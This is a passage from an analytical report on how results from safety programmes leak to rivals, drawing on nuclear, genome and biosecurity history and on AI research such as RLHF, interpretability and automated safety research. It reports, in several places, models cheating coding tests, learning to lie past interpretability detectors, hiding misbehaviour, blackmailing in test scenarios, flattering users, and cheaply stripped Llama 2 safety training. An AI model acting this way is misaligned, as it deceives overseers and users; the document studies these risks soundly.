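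The best case for slower spread rests on China's shortage of chips. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied Horinger, one of the country's largest AI data centres. They counted cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the computers could use, and used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably there. They estimate that Horinger has the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though the true figure could be between 36,000 and 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much, and they expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

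Somala and Bye estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026) that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. They expect American export controls to keep Huawei from catching up by 2030.

If only computing mattered, Chinese developers would be much further behind. At the historical rate of 3.5-fold a year, a developer with a fourteenth of the computing would need about two years to match the leader's present results, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is three months behind. The calculation is rough because developers can train a model across several data centres or use only part of one, but that alone can't explain such a large difference.

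Chinese companies have had other ways to keep up. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres abroad, and training on the outputs of American models. Trade data suggest that smugglers brought about $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Renting may matter more than smuggling. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which relays a report in the South China Morning Post, China is renting foreign computing power equivalent to a million H100s this year, or about twelve Horingers, and will be renting the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027.

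In November 2026, the American government and AI companies moved to close all three routes at once. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as a result. Parekh puts the earlier gap at three to six months.

Leading companies also publish much less than they used to, so new methods now spread mainly when employees change jobs or when someone else has the same idea. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers".

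Secrecy has probably slowed the followers, but they are not far behind. The average lag Dborin found stayed at about five months even while the leaders were publishing little. The philosopher Toby Ord is even more doubtful about secrecy. He argues that key ideas would leak even from a project as well guarded as Los Alamos, so rival teams would stay close behind (summarised in Hatz, 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*).

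Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can give a country time before its competitors catch up, but say the main question is how to use that time. If the new restrictions work as well as Ahmed suggests, they will add roughly three to six months to China's lag, much less than the two-year delay of the programme in the earlier worked example. They will not slow a careless developer in the United States.

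## How have rivals used the unfinished or shared work of earlier programmes?

A leading programme keeps its lead only while outsiders cannot use its work. Nobody can measure in advance how much time a programme's results will save careless developers (H in the timing condition), but historians have tried to estimate similar savings for a few earlier programmes.

Outsiders can benefit from a programme's work in four ways. They can steal it, or read it if the programme publishes it. People who did the work can leave and take their knowledge with them. Simply learning that something can be done also helps, because outsiders then know that their own effort is likely to succeed.

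### Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project

The Soviet Union stole about 10,000 typewritten pages of material from the American bomb project, according to a Soviet estimate cited in Ord (2022), *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. The most damaging spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the United States with the British mission. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* notes that two spies separately supplied the design of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists copied it for their first test in August 1949. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, wrote that espionage had let it bypass "many very labor-intensive phases" of the work (quoted in Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995).

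Americans began estimating how much time spying had saved the Soviet bomb programme soon after Fuchs confessed in 1950. That November, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission said Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) estimates that Fuchs and three others saved the Soviets at least 18 months. Neither the chairman nor the committee could see Soviet records, but later estimates are similar. Georgy Flerov, a physicist who had worked on the Soviet bomb, said the spies saved one or two years at most (Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017)). A recent estimate in History Today's *Catching Fuchs* is that Fuchs saved the Soviets six months to two years.

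The historian David Holloway thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, which implies a saving of two to three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that the intelligence saved any time, because Soviet scientists feared that the Americans had planted false information and laboriously checked and adapted everything the spies sent. He accepts that the material spared them a lot of uncertainty. The essay *Are you really in a race?* claims that the Soviet Union caught up in four years only because of espionage. Though worded more strongly, this is compatible with Holloway's view that the work would otherwise have taken six or seven years.

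Most estimates of how much time the spying saved therefore fall between one and three years. By those estimates, the American lead would have been five to seven years without the spies instead of four, so the theft cut it by between a fifth and about two-fifths.

That is a small gain for 10,000 pages, and the likely reason is that information was not what the Soviet Union lacked most. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, writes that a uranium shortage and run-down heavy industry slowed the project more than anything else. If designing a bomb and producing its fuel go on side by side, the bomb is ready only when the slower of the two is finished. The figures below are invented:

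| Case | Years to design the bomb | Years to produce the fuel | Bomb ready after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 6 | 5 | 6 years |
| Stolen design | 2 | 5 | 5 years |
| Stolen design and captured uranium | 2 | 4 | 4 years |

A country that steals a design might skip four years of work but finish only one year sooner, because it still has to wait for the fuel. *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018) describes how Soviet scientists found about a hundred tons of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945. Kurchatov reckoned that it saved a year in building their first, experimental reactor. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet project, but only about a sixth of them were in its laboratories and plants. Most of the others were looking for uranium, mining it or putting up buildings, and stolen documents could do little to replace their work.

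Historians also disagree about whether gaining a year or two mattered. History Today's article calls the gain insignificant compared with a nuclear confrontation that lasted decades. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that it may have changed the course of the early Cold War. It says Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he expected his own bomb to deter the Americans. Even one year can decide whether a safety programme meets its deadline.

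Having partners also increased the risk of spying. Fuchs joined through the British mission, and the Americans accepted Britain's assurance that he was trustworthy without checking further. Two of the other three people on the committee's list had also come through the British and Canadian projects. Working alone would have reduced the leaks but not stopped them, because some important spies were American, including Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos who was not on the committee's list.

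### What the Smyth Report gave away

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published the Smyth Report, a book-length account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth. General Groves, who ran the project, wanted a clear line between what its former employees could discuss and what they had to keep secret. He cared most about protecting technical details, and thought newspapers would soon work out the general picture, such as which ways of producing bomb fuel had succeeded. According to Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog on nuclear secrecy, critics at the time argued that the general picture was the real guide to building a bomb, and that anyone who followed it would discover the details on the way.

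Soviet officials quickly had the report translated. In *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (2011), a discussion of Gordin's book by a group of historians, Schweber and Wellerstein write that the report showed the Soviets exactly what scope and direction a successful programme needed. Barton Bernstein, another contributor, thinks it is still unclear how much time this saved. Ord thinks the report helped the Soviet Union relatively little, because spies had already supplied much of the same information, but would have greatly helped other countries.

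Gordin rates the published book more highly, as a checklist of problems and a textbook for the thousands of engineers whom the Soviet government drafted into the project. Managers could hand it out, which they couldn't do with the stolen papers. Only Kurchatov and Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the project, saw all the intelligence. Kurchatov couldn't tell his scientists where his information came from, and some of them attributed it to his remarkable intuition.

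The first version of the report contained a sentence about a technical problem that the Americans had meant to keep secret. They removed the sentence from the next version, but Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

Spying and publication gave the Soviets some of the same information, so the time saved by each can't simply be added up. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom Ord cites, estimates that spying saved two years, mainly because the Soviets learned in March 1943 that reactors could produce bomb fuel. He assumes that they would otherwise have found out in August 1945, when the Americans published the Smyth Report. Either source would have saved the Soviets more time without the other.

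### Knowing that it can be done

By the autumn of 1941, the Soviet Union had a British report explaining that an atomic bomb was feasible, about as early as American scientists had it. Officials in Moscow did nothing with it. German troops were advancing on the city, and Beria suspected the information was a trap. Without any stolen papers, the Soviet physicist Flerov noticed that nobody in American journals had responded to an article of his, and correctly inferred that physicists there had stopped publishing because they were working on a bomb. He wrote to a member of the Soviet defence committee's scientific staff, and later to Stalin.

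The Soviet project remained small for the rest of the war. In May 1945 its leaders asked for about 400 more people. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima in August, Stalin made the bomb the country's highest priority.

Ord explains that proof of feasibility matters so much because a government loses its money if its project fails, and before the first bomb was built, nobody knew whether it would take years or decades. Suppose a project costs 10 and success is worth 30. A government that sees a one-in-four chance of success has an expected return of 7.5, less than the cost, so it stays out. If another country's success raises that chance to nine in ten, the expected return rises to 27 and the project looks well worth the cost.

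Hiroshima also gave Stalin a stronger motive, since a rival now had a weapon that he lacked, so proof that the bomb was feasible doesn't fully explain his response. But four years of secret reports had not produced a similar one. Even if a programme restricts access to its documents, a successful public demonstration shows everyone that the technology works.

### A. Q. Khan and Urenco

The most consequential nuclear leak after the war came from an employee of a contractor. In March 1970 Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom agreed to develop gas centrifuges together. The machines enrich uranium for power stations and can also enrich it for bombs. Their industrial partners founded a joint company, Urenco, the following year, according to Nuclear Engineering International. From 1972 a Pakistani metallurgist, Abdul Qadeer Khan, worked for a Dutch engineering firm that did research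 for Urenco's Dutch partner. The partners worked in different languages, and Khan was given German technical documents to translate. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of companies that made the parts.

A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict on procedural grounds. FFI (2007), a report from Norway's defence research institute, still describes his theft as presumed. There is no generally accepted estimate of how much time he saved Pakistan, which tested its first bombs in 1998. The National Security Archive, an American group that publishes declassified documents, has released a contractor's study for the US Atomic Energy Commission. The study found that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant, but would need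 help from more experienced countries to do it quickly. The archive cites Pakistan as an example of a country that had such help.

In 2004 Khan admitted that he had sold enrichment technology beyond Pakistan. His customers included Iran and Libya, and each buyer could in turn pass on the designs that Urenco had lost control of.

People can carry knowledge to a rival without taking any documents. The congressional committee ranked Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist who disappeared behind the Iron Curtain in 1950, as the second most damaging person on its list. It had no proof that he had spied, but reasoned that the Soviet Union now had his memory and his scientific ability. Nikolaus Riehl, who had produced uranium metal for Germany's wartime project, later produced it for the Soviet project and received the Soviet Union's highest honour. The United States even deported Qian Xuesen,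 a Chinese-born aerospace engineer who had lost his place in American research over unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build China's missiles.

### Do leaks matter if others can work it out alone?

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, has made the strongest case against worrying too much about leaks. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp concludes that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls could deny them. Secret American and British government studies had supported this view.

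Kemp argues that the technology stood still while everyone's engineering improved. He told MIT News in *3 Questions* that access to technology was once a real barrier, but that this barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. He therefore wants governments to concentrate on why states want nuclear weapons. Most of the countries that can enrich uranium, such as Italy and Sweden, have never built a bomb. Restricted Data's *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012), which discusses an earlier article by Kemp, also argues that technical barriers alone can't stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

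This is good evidence that blocking leaks will not permanently stop a technology from spreading, but weaker evidence that leaks save no time. A country that could have built centrifuges alone in ten years may build them in six with someone else's designs, and the timing condition depends on those four years. Many of the independent programmes were also in no hurry.

Kemp's history suggests that a leak helps most when a technology is new. A leak can't save an outsider more time than they would have needed to do the same work alone, and that time shrinks as tools and training improve. Khan left the Netherlands when the work was just starting to get easier for outsiders. Twenty years later, the same documents would have saved a competent country much less time.

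### The genome project and its competitor

The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded international effort begun in 1990, aimed to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA by 2005. In 1996 its leading laboratories agreed to put new stretches of sequence online for free within 24 hours. Two years later the geneticist Craig Venter, who had once worked for the US National Institutes of Health, one of the project's main funders, started a company called Celera to sequence the genome first and sell access to the results.

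Celera used the public data as well as its own. In its February 2001 paper in *Science*, the company reported that it had read each letter of the genome about 5.1 times on average in nine months. Data from the public project added the equivalent of another 2.9 readings, or 36 per cent of the total. At Celera's pace, that much sequencing would have taken about five more months. The public project couldn't freely use Celera's data in return.

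Scientists argued about how much Celera had depended on this help. Three leaders of the public project, Robert Waterston, Eric Lander and John Sulston, wrote in 2002 that the borrowed data also contained information about how the pieces fitted together, so Celera had not shown that its own method worked. Celera's scientists denied this, and in 2004 they published a version of the genome assembled from the company's data alone. Celera could probably have produced a usable genome without the public project, though its 2001 version would have been less complete.

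The competition also sped up the public project. A few months after Celera's launch, the public project's leaders moved their finishing date from 2005 to 2003, and they met it. Faster sequencing machines arrived around the same time, so the project would probably have beaten its original date anyway. But the rush to produce a first draft by June 2000 is hard to explain without Celera.

Openness also had large benefits, because researchers everywhere could use the data years before the project ended. The economist Heidi Williams later compared genes that Celera had sequenced first, and temporarily protected as its property, with genes that had always been public. The protected genes led to about 20 to 30 per cent less later research and product development. If the public project had hidden its data to hold Celera back, later work across the whole genome would have fallen by a similar amount.

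The Human Genome Project could accept the risk of helping Celera because, if Celera had won, the public would have lost money and some freedom to do research. A genome sequence was not dangerous in the way a bomb is, and Celera was a rival but not a careless developer. Openness does far more harm if a competitor could use the data to build something dangerous.

### When protective work creates the danger

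The Soviet weapons programme may have obtained one of its smallpox strains through the campaign to eradicate the disease, a purely protective project. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that Soviet military laboratories made weapons from a strain that a Soviet medical team had brought back from India in 1967 while helping with eradication. Jonathan Tucker, a scholar of biological weapons, also described the strain's military use in *Scourge*, his 2001 history of smallpox. Most of the evidence comes from former insiders, and Russia has not opened the military archives that could settle the matter.

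Even if the account is right, the campaign didn't give the Soviet Union its first smallpox weapon, because the Soviets already had one. The campaign's success probably increased the danger more than the sample did. Once the disease was gone, countries stopped routine vaccination, and people born since then have no protection against a deliberate release. The benefits of eradication still far outweighed this danger, given how many people smallpox had been killing every year.

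Governments have also shared dangerous technology in an attempt to control it. From 1953, the American Atoms for Peace initiative offered other countries help with civilian nuclear power. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, judges that the initiative probably made nuclear weapons spread faster, but that it also produced much of the system that now limits them.

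A more recent dispute concerns programmes that look for viruses before they cause pandemics. In October 2021 USAID, the American foreign aid agency, announced DEEP VZN, a five-year, $125 million project to collect samples in up to a dozen countries, find thousands of unknown animal viruses and identify those most likely to threaten people. Supporters hoped it would give scientists a head start on vaccines and show where outbreaks were likely to begin.

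Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, objected that a public list of the most threatening viruses would also help anyone who wanted to start a pandemic. The number of people with the necessary skills is growing, so a list that was fairly safe to publish at first might not remain so, and nobody could withdraw it. As an invented example, suppose each skilled person has a one in 10,000 chance of misusing the list in a given year. With 100 such people, the chance that somebody does is about 1 per cent a year, and with 10,000 it is about 63 per cent.

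Other biologists doubted that the project would work. Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen had argued in 2018 that nobody could predict which animal viruses would cause pandemics, and that governments would do more good by spending the money on monitoring infections in people. If they were right, the list would have been of little use to anyone, including an attacker. Success would have made Esvelt's worry most serious, but it would also have helped vaccine developers most. The BMJ reported in September 2023 that USAID had ended DEEP VZN. Nobody is known to have misused its results, so the case shows only that a protective programme can lose support because of what outsiders might do with its findings.

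### What made a result useful to outsiders

The outsiders who gained most were already able to do most of the work themselves.

| Outsider | What it obtained | What still held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Bomb design and production methods | Uranium and factories |
| Pakistan | Centrifuge designs and suppliers' names | Building and running a plant |
| Libya | Centrifuge designs and equipment | Too few people able to use them |
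| Celera | Published DNA sequence | Very little |

Khan's network sold Libya much of what Pakistan had started with, but Libya never got a working plant. It gave up the programme and most of the equipment went to the United States, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. Kemp blames the failure on Libya's political and bureaucratic institutions, which could not run a research programme. Soviet physicists could use what they stole because they had been doing similar research since 1939. A leak therefore helps the closest followers most, and they are also the most likely to determine T.

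A result also saved more time if it solved the problem that was delaying the outsider. Khan took the means of producing bomb fuel, which was the hardest part of building a bomb for most countries. The bomb design that Fuchs supplied was just as secret, but it couldn't make up for a shortage of uranium.

Some of the most useful information was simply which approach had worked. Of the Americans' three kinds of uranium plant, the one Fuchs had worked on proved far superior, so the Soviets could avoid some of the Americans' expensive mistakes. Keeping a design secret does little to protect this knowledge, because an outsider may only need to hear which approach the leader kept and which it dropped.

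Outsiders gained more from results they could trust and easily copy. Nobody could recall Khan's designs once they had spread, although Groves had been able to buy up most of the world's known uranium. The Soviets had to check their stolen papers for false information, whereas Celera could use the genome project's data immediately because the project had published it.

A programme's members, like outsiders, need reliable, easily shared results that solve their hardest problems, so making a result less useful to outsiders will often make it less useful to members too. The smallpox vaccine was an exception because it made every country that used it safer without bringing any of them closer to a weapon.

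## Which results of work on safe AI could speed up dangerous AI?

Many results of AI safety research also make AI systems more reliable or easier to direct, and customers pay for both. A developer can use these results to build a more useful system without adopting the precautions that were meant to go with them.

Suppose a safety team finds a way to make an AI agent follow each instruction correctly 99 per cent of the time instead of 95. On a task with 50 steps, the chance of getting every step right rises from about 8 per cent (0.95<sup>50</sup>) to about 61 per cent (0.99<sup>50</sup>). The team may have wanted an agent that reliably stops when told to, but the same training works for any instruction. A careless developer could use it to build an agent that speeds up development of the next, more dangerous model.

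### Human feedback and ChatGPT

The longest argument about this concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's answers and pick the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score r. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

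so an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73 per cent of the time. The developer then trains the original model to give answers with high scores.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, wanted a way to train AI towards goals that nobody can write down precisely. In an early demonstration, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. The commercial value of RLHF became clear in 2022. Early that year, OpenAI reported that its raters preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, which also used RLHF, came out that November.

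Christiano defended this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. A critic replied in the comments that RLHF was mostly responsible for ChatGPT's success, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic guessed that the race advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have. The critic added that companies had plenty of time to copy RLHF after GPT-3, but only Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, had done so.

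Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a chatbot that was easy for anyone to try, at a time when few people had noticed how good language models had become. He thought training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that the team that built ChatGPT would have found RLHF or something equally good without him. He guessed that his work at OpenAI sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent while he was there, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He expected that holding RLHF back would have gained little time, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested faster once they noticed how good it was.

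He argues that work on RLHF has benefits because researchers need to build simple methods before they can test harder ones, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Debate uses many of the same techniques as RLHF.

Both numbers are estimates rather than measurements, and they cover different things. Christiano estimated his own contribution, while the critic estimated the effect of a famous product. If others would soon have invented RLHF, as claimed, the early research did little to speed up dangerous AI, but it also gave safety researchers only a short head start. The critic seems right that the money mattered, though, because investors who saw ChatGPT succeed paid for more chips, which help with every kind of AI research.

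### Looking inside AI models

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks. Safety researchers hope to use it to detect when a model is hiding something, but a good explanation of how a system works can also help engineers improve it.

In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a language model that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what followed it. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared in a text, they help the model predict "Potter" the next time it reads "Harry". Other researchers used this finding to design H3, a language model meant to process long texts with less computation, and then a successor called Hyena. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* concludes that these two designs would probably not bring powerful AI much closer, but that they show there is a real risk of safety research speeding up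 AI progress. A later design, Mamba, built on H3, and some companies now sell models that combine Mamba with the standard architecture. It is not known how much the work on induction heads contributed to these models.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives several more examples of interpretability improving AI. In 2013, for instance, two researchers used a new method for examining image classifiers to build a better classifier than anyone else had. Potts, who works on interpretability, could not point to a comparable success in safety. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users to an extreme degree, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, interpretability played no part.

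Researchers disagree about how much of this work to publish. Those who favour publishing point out that the field is small and needs criticism and recruits, which are hard to attract with private results. Opponents reply that most people who read machine-learning papers want to build more capable models, and that a published idea can't be taken back. A compromise is to show risky findings to a few trusted colleagues first and publish the rest. Some also think that a researcher who expects a result to be too dangerous to publish should usually choose a different project.

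The good record so far is only weak evidence that future results will be harmless. Interpretability may have done little for capabilities only because it hasn't yet explained much. Tools good enough to detect a deceptive model would have to explain far more, and would probably be much more useful to engineers too. A few findings are also likely to have most of the effect, so a researcher can't infer much about the next publication from several harmless ones.

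Some developers now want to use interpretability during training. In its February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, the interpretability company Goodfire gives the example of a model trained on mathematics written in the style of a pirate. The model gets better at mathematics but also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire wants to identify what a model would learn from each training example and keep only the useful part. It expects this to help models learn from fewer examples and align better with what people want.

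But safety researchers had hoped to keep interpretability as an independent check that models aren't trained on. If a developer trains a model against a lie detector, the model may learn to lie in ways the detector misses. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* discusses the worry that training on a tool eventually makes the tool worse. If so, a developer who used interpretability to improve a product would also weaken a safety method, and the programme would need more time to find a replacement.

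Goodfire proposes to train with some tools and test with others. It also reports that, in an experiment on reducing false statements, a detector run on a frozen copy of the model still worked on the trained model after extensive training. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends such experiments because nobody yet knows which tools would break. Its author doubts that leading companies will use the technique soon, since they would have to change complicated training systems. A commenter replied that the change would take a few days, which, if correct, would not delay companies for long.

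### Machine-checked proof

The proof tools that came out of Safeguarded AI are useful to AI companies for training models to write software. Developers often train a model to do this by rewarding code that passes a set of tests. The model can cheat, for example by working out what the tests contain and returning the expected answers. Tests also cover very few of the possible inputs. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, so a million tests check about one in 18 trillion.

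A model trained with a proof tool has to prove that its code meets the stated requirements for every possible input, and a small trusted program checks the proof. This makes the reward much harder to obtain by cheating, so the model has less chance to learn to cheat, and the developer can train it for longer before the reward stops being a good guide.

ARIA is making its toolkit open partly so that AI companies can use it in this way. Dalrymple called this a "win-win", because models that are better at proofs also make the toolkit more useful to everyone else. The first use he had in mind was a verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now send data over the internet that they once sent over private wires.

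ARIA's toolkit will probably save careless developers little time, because free proof tools already existed. Google DeepMind had used one of them, Lean, to train AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. But a proof only guarantees the properties its author specified, so someone building a dangerous system could also use proofs to make it more dependable.

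### AI systems that do safety research

Several AI companies plan to have AI do much of their safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, explain why, although they oppose racing. Safety researchers need to study advanced models, because findings about weak models may not apply to strong ones. Advanced models could also do some of the research, as OpenAI's Superalignment team had intended. *The Checklist*, a plan for making AI safe, relies heavily on AI doing this research. According to the plan, if safeguards are good enough by the time AI is broadly superhuman, it will probably be because AI greatly sped up safety research beforehand.

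An AI system that can do safety research by designing experiments, writing code and interpreting results can use the same skills to make AI more capable. The company decides which work the system does through the instructions and the number of chips it gives the system. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) divides a company's computing between customers, capability research and safety research, and notes that computing used for safety is unavailable for the other two. A company with a promising automated researcher will therefore always have a commercial reason to move it from safety to other work.

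The table shows what happens to the programme in the earlier worked example if AI speeds up research but not adoption, assuming no agreed delay and no leaks.

| Speed of safety research | Speed of capability research | Years needed | Years available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 6 + 1 = 7 | 4 |
| 2 times | 2 times | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2 |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 | 2 |
| 8 times | 2 times | 0.75 + 1 = 1.75 | 2 |

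If capability research doubled in speed, safety research would have to become more than six times as fast for the programme to finish in time. If capability research became four times as fast, the year needed for adoption would take up all the available time, and no speedup in safety research would be enough.

It isn't clear whether AI speeds up safety research or capability research more. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies test AI on both kinds of task, and ask their safety and capability teams how much time AI saves them. Most existing tests cover software engineering, so they help little with this comparison. Safety is also harder to measure than capability, partly because a model may hide its misbehaviour.

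AI is better at research when the answers are easy to check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports early evidence from two case studies that agents could not yet carry out open-ended AI research on their own. If safety research is more open-ended than capabilities research, today's systems probably help capabilities research more. This evidence is thin, however, because it comes from only two case studies, done in July, and the systems are improving quickly.

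Experts also disagree about how far the acceleration will go. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a small study in which forecasters considered a future where AI does month-long research projects better than people. They gave an 18 per cent chance that progress would then triple in pace, with six years' worth happening in two. METR has since estimated that Anthropic is already improving its models about twice as fast as before.

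Automation could also make research easier to supervise, since AI agents leave detailed records that other AI systems can read. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers might use the time they save for oversight, or might use it to make AI more capable, which would leave more to oversee.

### Brain emulation

Some people have proposed making safe AI by copying a human brain. Researchers would scan a brain in enough detail to simulate it on a computer. The approach is attractive because the simulation should have human motives, which people understand better than those of an unfamiliar machine.

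In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that work towards emulating a whole brain might produce brain-like AI first. Scientists would learn how parts of the brain work long before they could copy a whole one, and AI developers could use that knowledge to build AI with some of the brain's methods but not its motives. Bostrom thought this might be more dangerous than AI designed from scratch. Even if emulation came first, somebody might still build other kinds of AI later, in which case humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions.

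Brain research has already helped AI in this way. The networks that transformed image recognition in the 2010s used an arrangement inspired by studies of the cat's visual system from around 1960. Engineers needed only one idea from those studies, but an emulation has to get everything important right. Biologists mapped the 302 nerve cells of a worm in 1986, and decades later still could not use the map to reproduce all of the worm's behaviour. In 2024 researchers published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells, while a human brain has about 600,000 times as many.

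Bostrom's worry now seems less pressing, because AI has advanced a long way with little help from brain scans. Emulation research would probably save careless developers little time today. The bigger problem is that they would almost certainly build dangerous AI before the emulation research was finished.

### Do safety tests measure safety?

If safety and capability research overlap this much, a funder may find it hard to know which one it is paying for. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how well the two can be told apart. They gave 26 chat models 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined the results into one capability score that captured about 71 per cent of the variation between models. They then measured the correlation between the models' rankings on capability and on common safety tests, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and −1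 means they are exactly reversed.

| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday morality | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | BBQ Ambiguous | −0.37 |
| Behaving ethically in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
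| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |

The capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so the top three safety tests were at least as closely tied to capability as the capability tests were to each other. A company could raise its scores on those safety tests by training a bigger model and call the result a safety advance, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". Another test in the study, GPQA, was partly intended for experiments on supervising AI that knows more than its supervisors, but two years later other researchers were using it to measure general knowledge.

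The study shows that better capabilities can raise safety scores, but not that safety methods make models more capable, so it is only indirect evidence about H. A programme that judged its researchers by such scores would reward them for capability research, and other developers could then use the results.

Later studies had more mixed findings. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) collected results from 53 models on 56 tests. More capable models again tended to do better on tests of ethics and bias, but they tended to do worse on tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour. Scores on tests of whether models refuse harmful requests were less closely tied to capability, but the models that did well on them also tended to refuse harmless requests. This makes a model less useful, and a careless developer has no reason to copy a method that annoys customers.

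Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents in *Safety, or Just Capability?* and found that models with more general knowledge were better at completing tasks, with a correlation of 0.60 across 20 models. More knowledgeable models tended to behave worse in fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone or leak information. That correlation was −0.44 across 21 models but only −0.16 across 40, so the relationship may be weak or absent. Some models from different companies had similar knowledge but very different safety scores, which suggests that developers' choices affect safety.

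A safety programme can also fund improvements that bigger models alone would not bring. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, found that training aimed at safety reduced agents' weaknesses by much more than greater capability alone would predict.

### When usefulness helps the programme

Usefulness can also shorten A, because developers don't need a treaty, subsidy or inspector to adopt measures that improve their products. By the end of 2023, Anthropic, Google and Meta were using human feedback to train chatbots, although nobody had required them to.

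Suppose a new safety method saves careless developers three months, but is so useful that everyone adopts it in six months instead of two years. The programme loses three months to the careless developers' faster progress and gains 18 from faster adoption, for a net gain of 15 months. If nothing else changes, a useful method helps whenever it shortens adoption by more than it speeds up careless developers.

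This assumes that a developer who wants the usefulness has to take the safety as well, but developers can use human feedback to get the usefulness alone. A company can tell its raters to reward helpful answers whether or not they are harmful. Anyone with the model's parameters can also remove its safety training later. In 2023 the researchers Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. An automated safety researcher is even easier to redirect, because its owner only has to give it a different task.

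If careless developers remove the method's safety features, they haven't adopted it, so A doesn't fall and H still rises by three months. The method may still usefully reduce accidents among developers who use it properly, but it doesn't bring the programme closer to meeting its deadline.

Quick adoption of one method also doesn't mean quick adoption of the final result. People can't reliably judge answers they don't understand, so few safety researchers expect ordinary human feedback to be enough for AI much more capable than its raters. The success of human feedback may still shorten A a little, because companies now have staff and training systems that could adopt a better method.

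Careless developers get the least help from a method when they would soon have found it themselves, or when something else is holding them back. A developer who is short of chips gains little from a better training signal. But a method that makes AI much more profitable attracts investment that developers can spend on chips, so a funder who counts only the research time saved will underestimate H.

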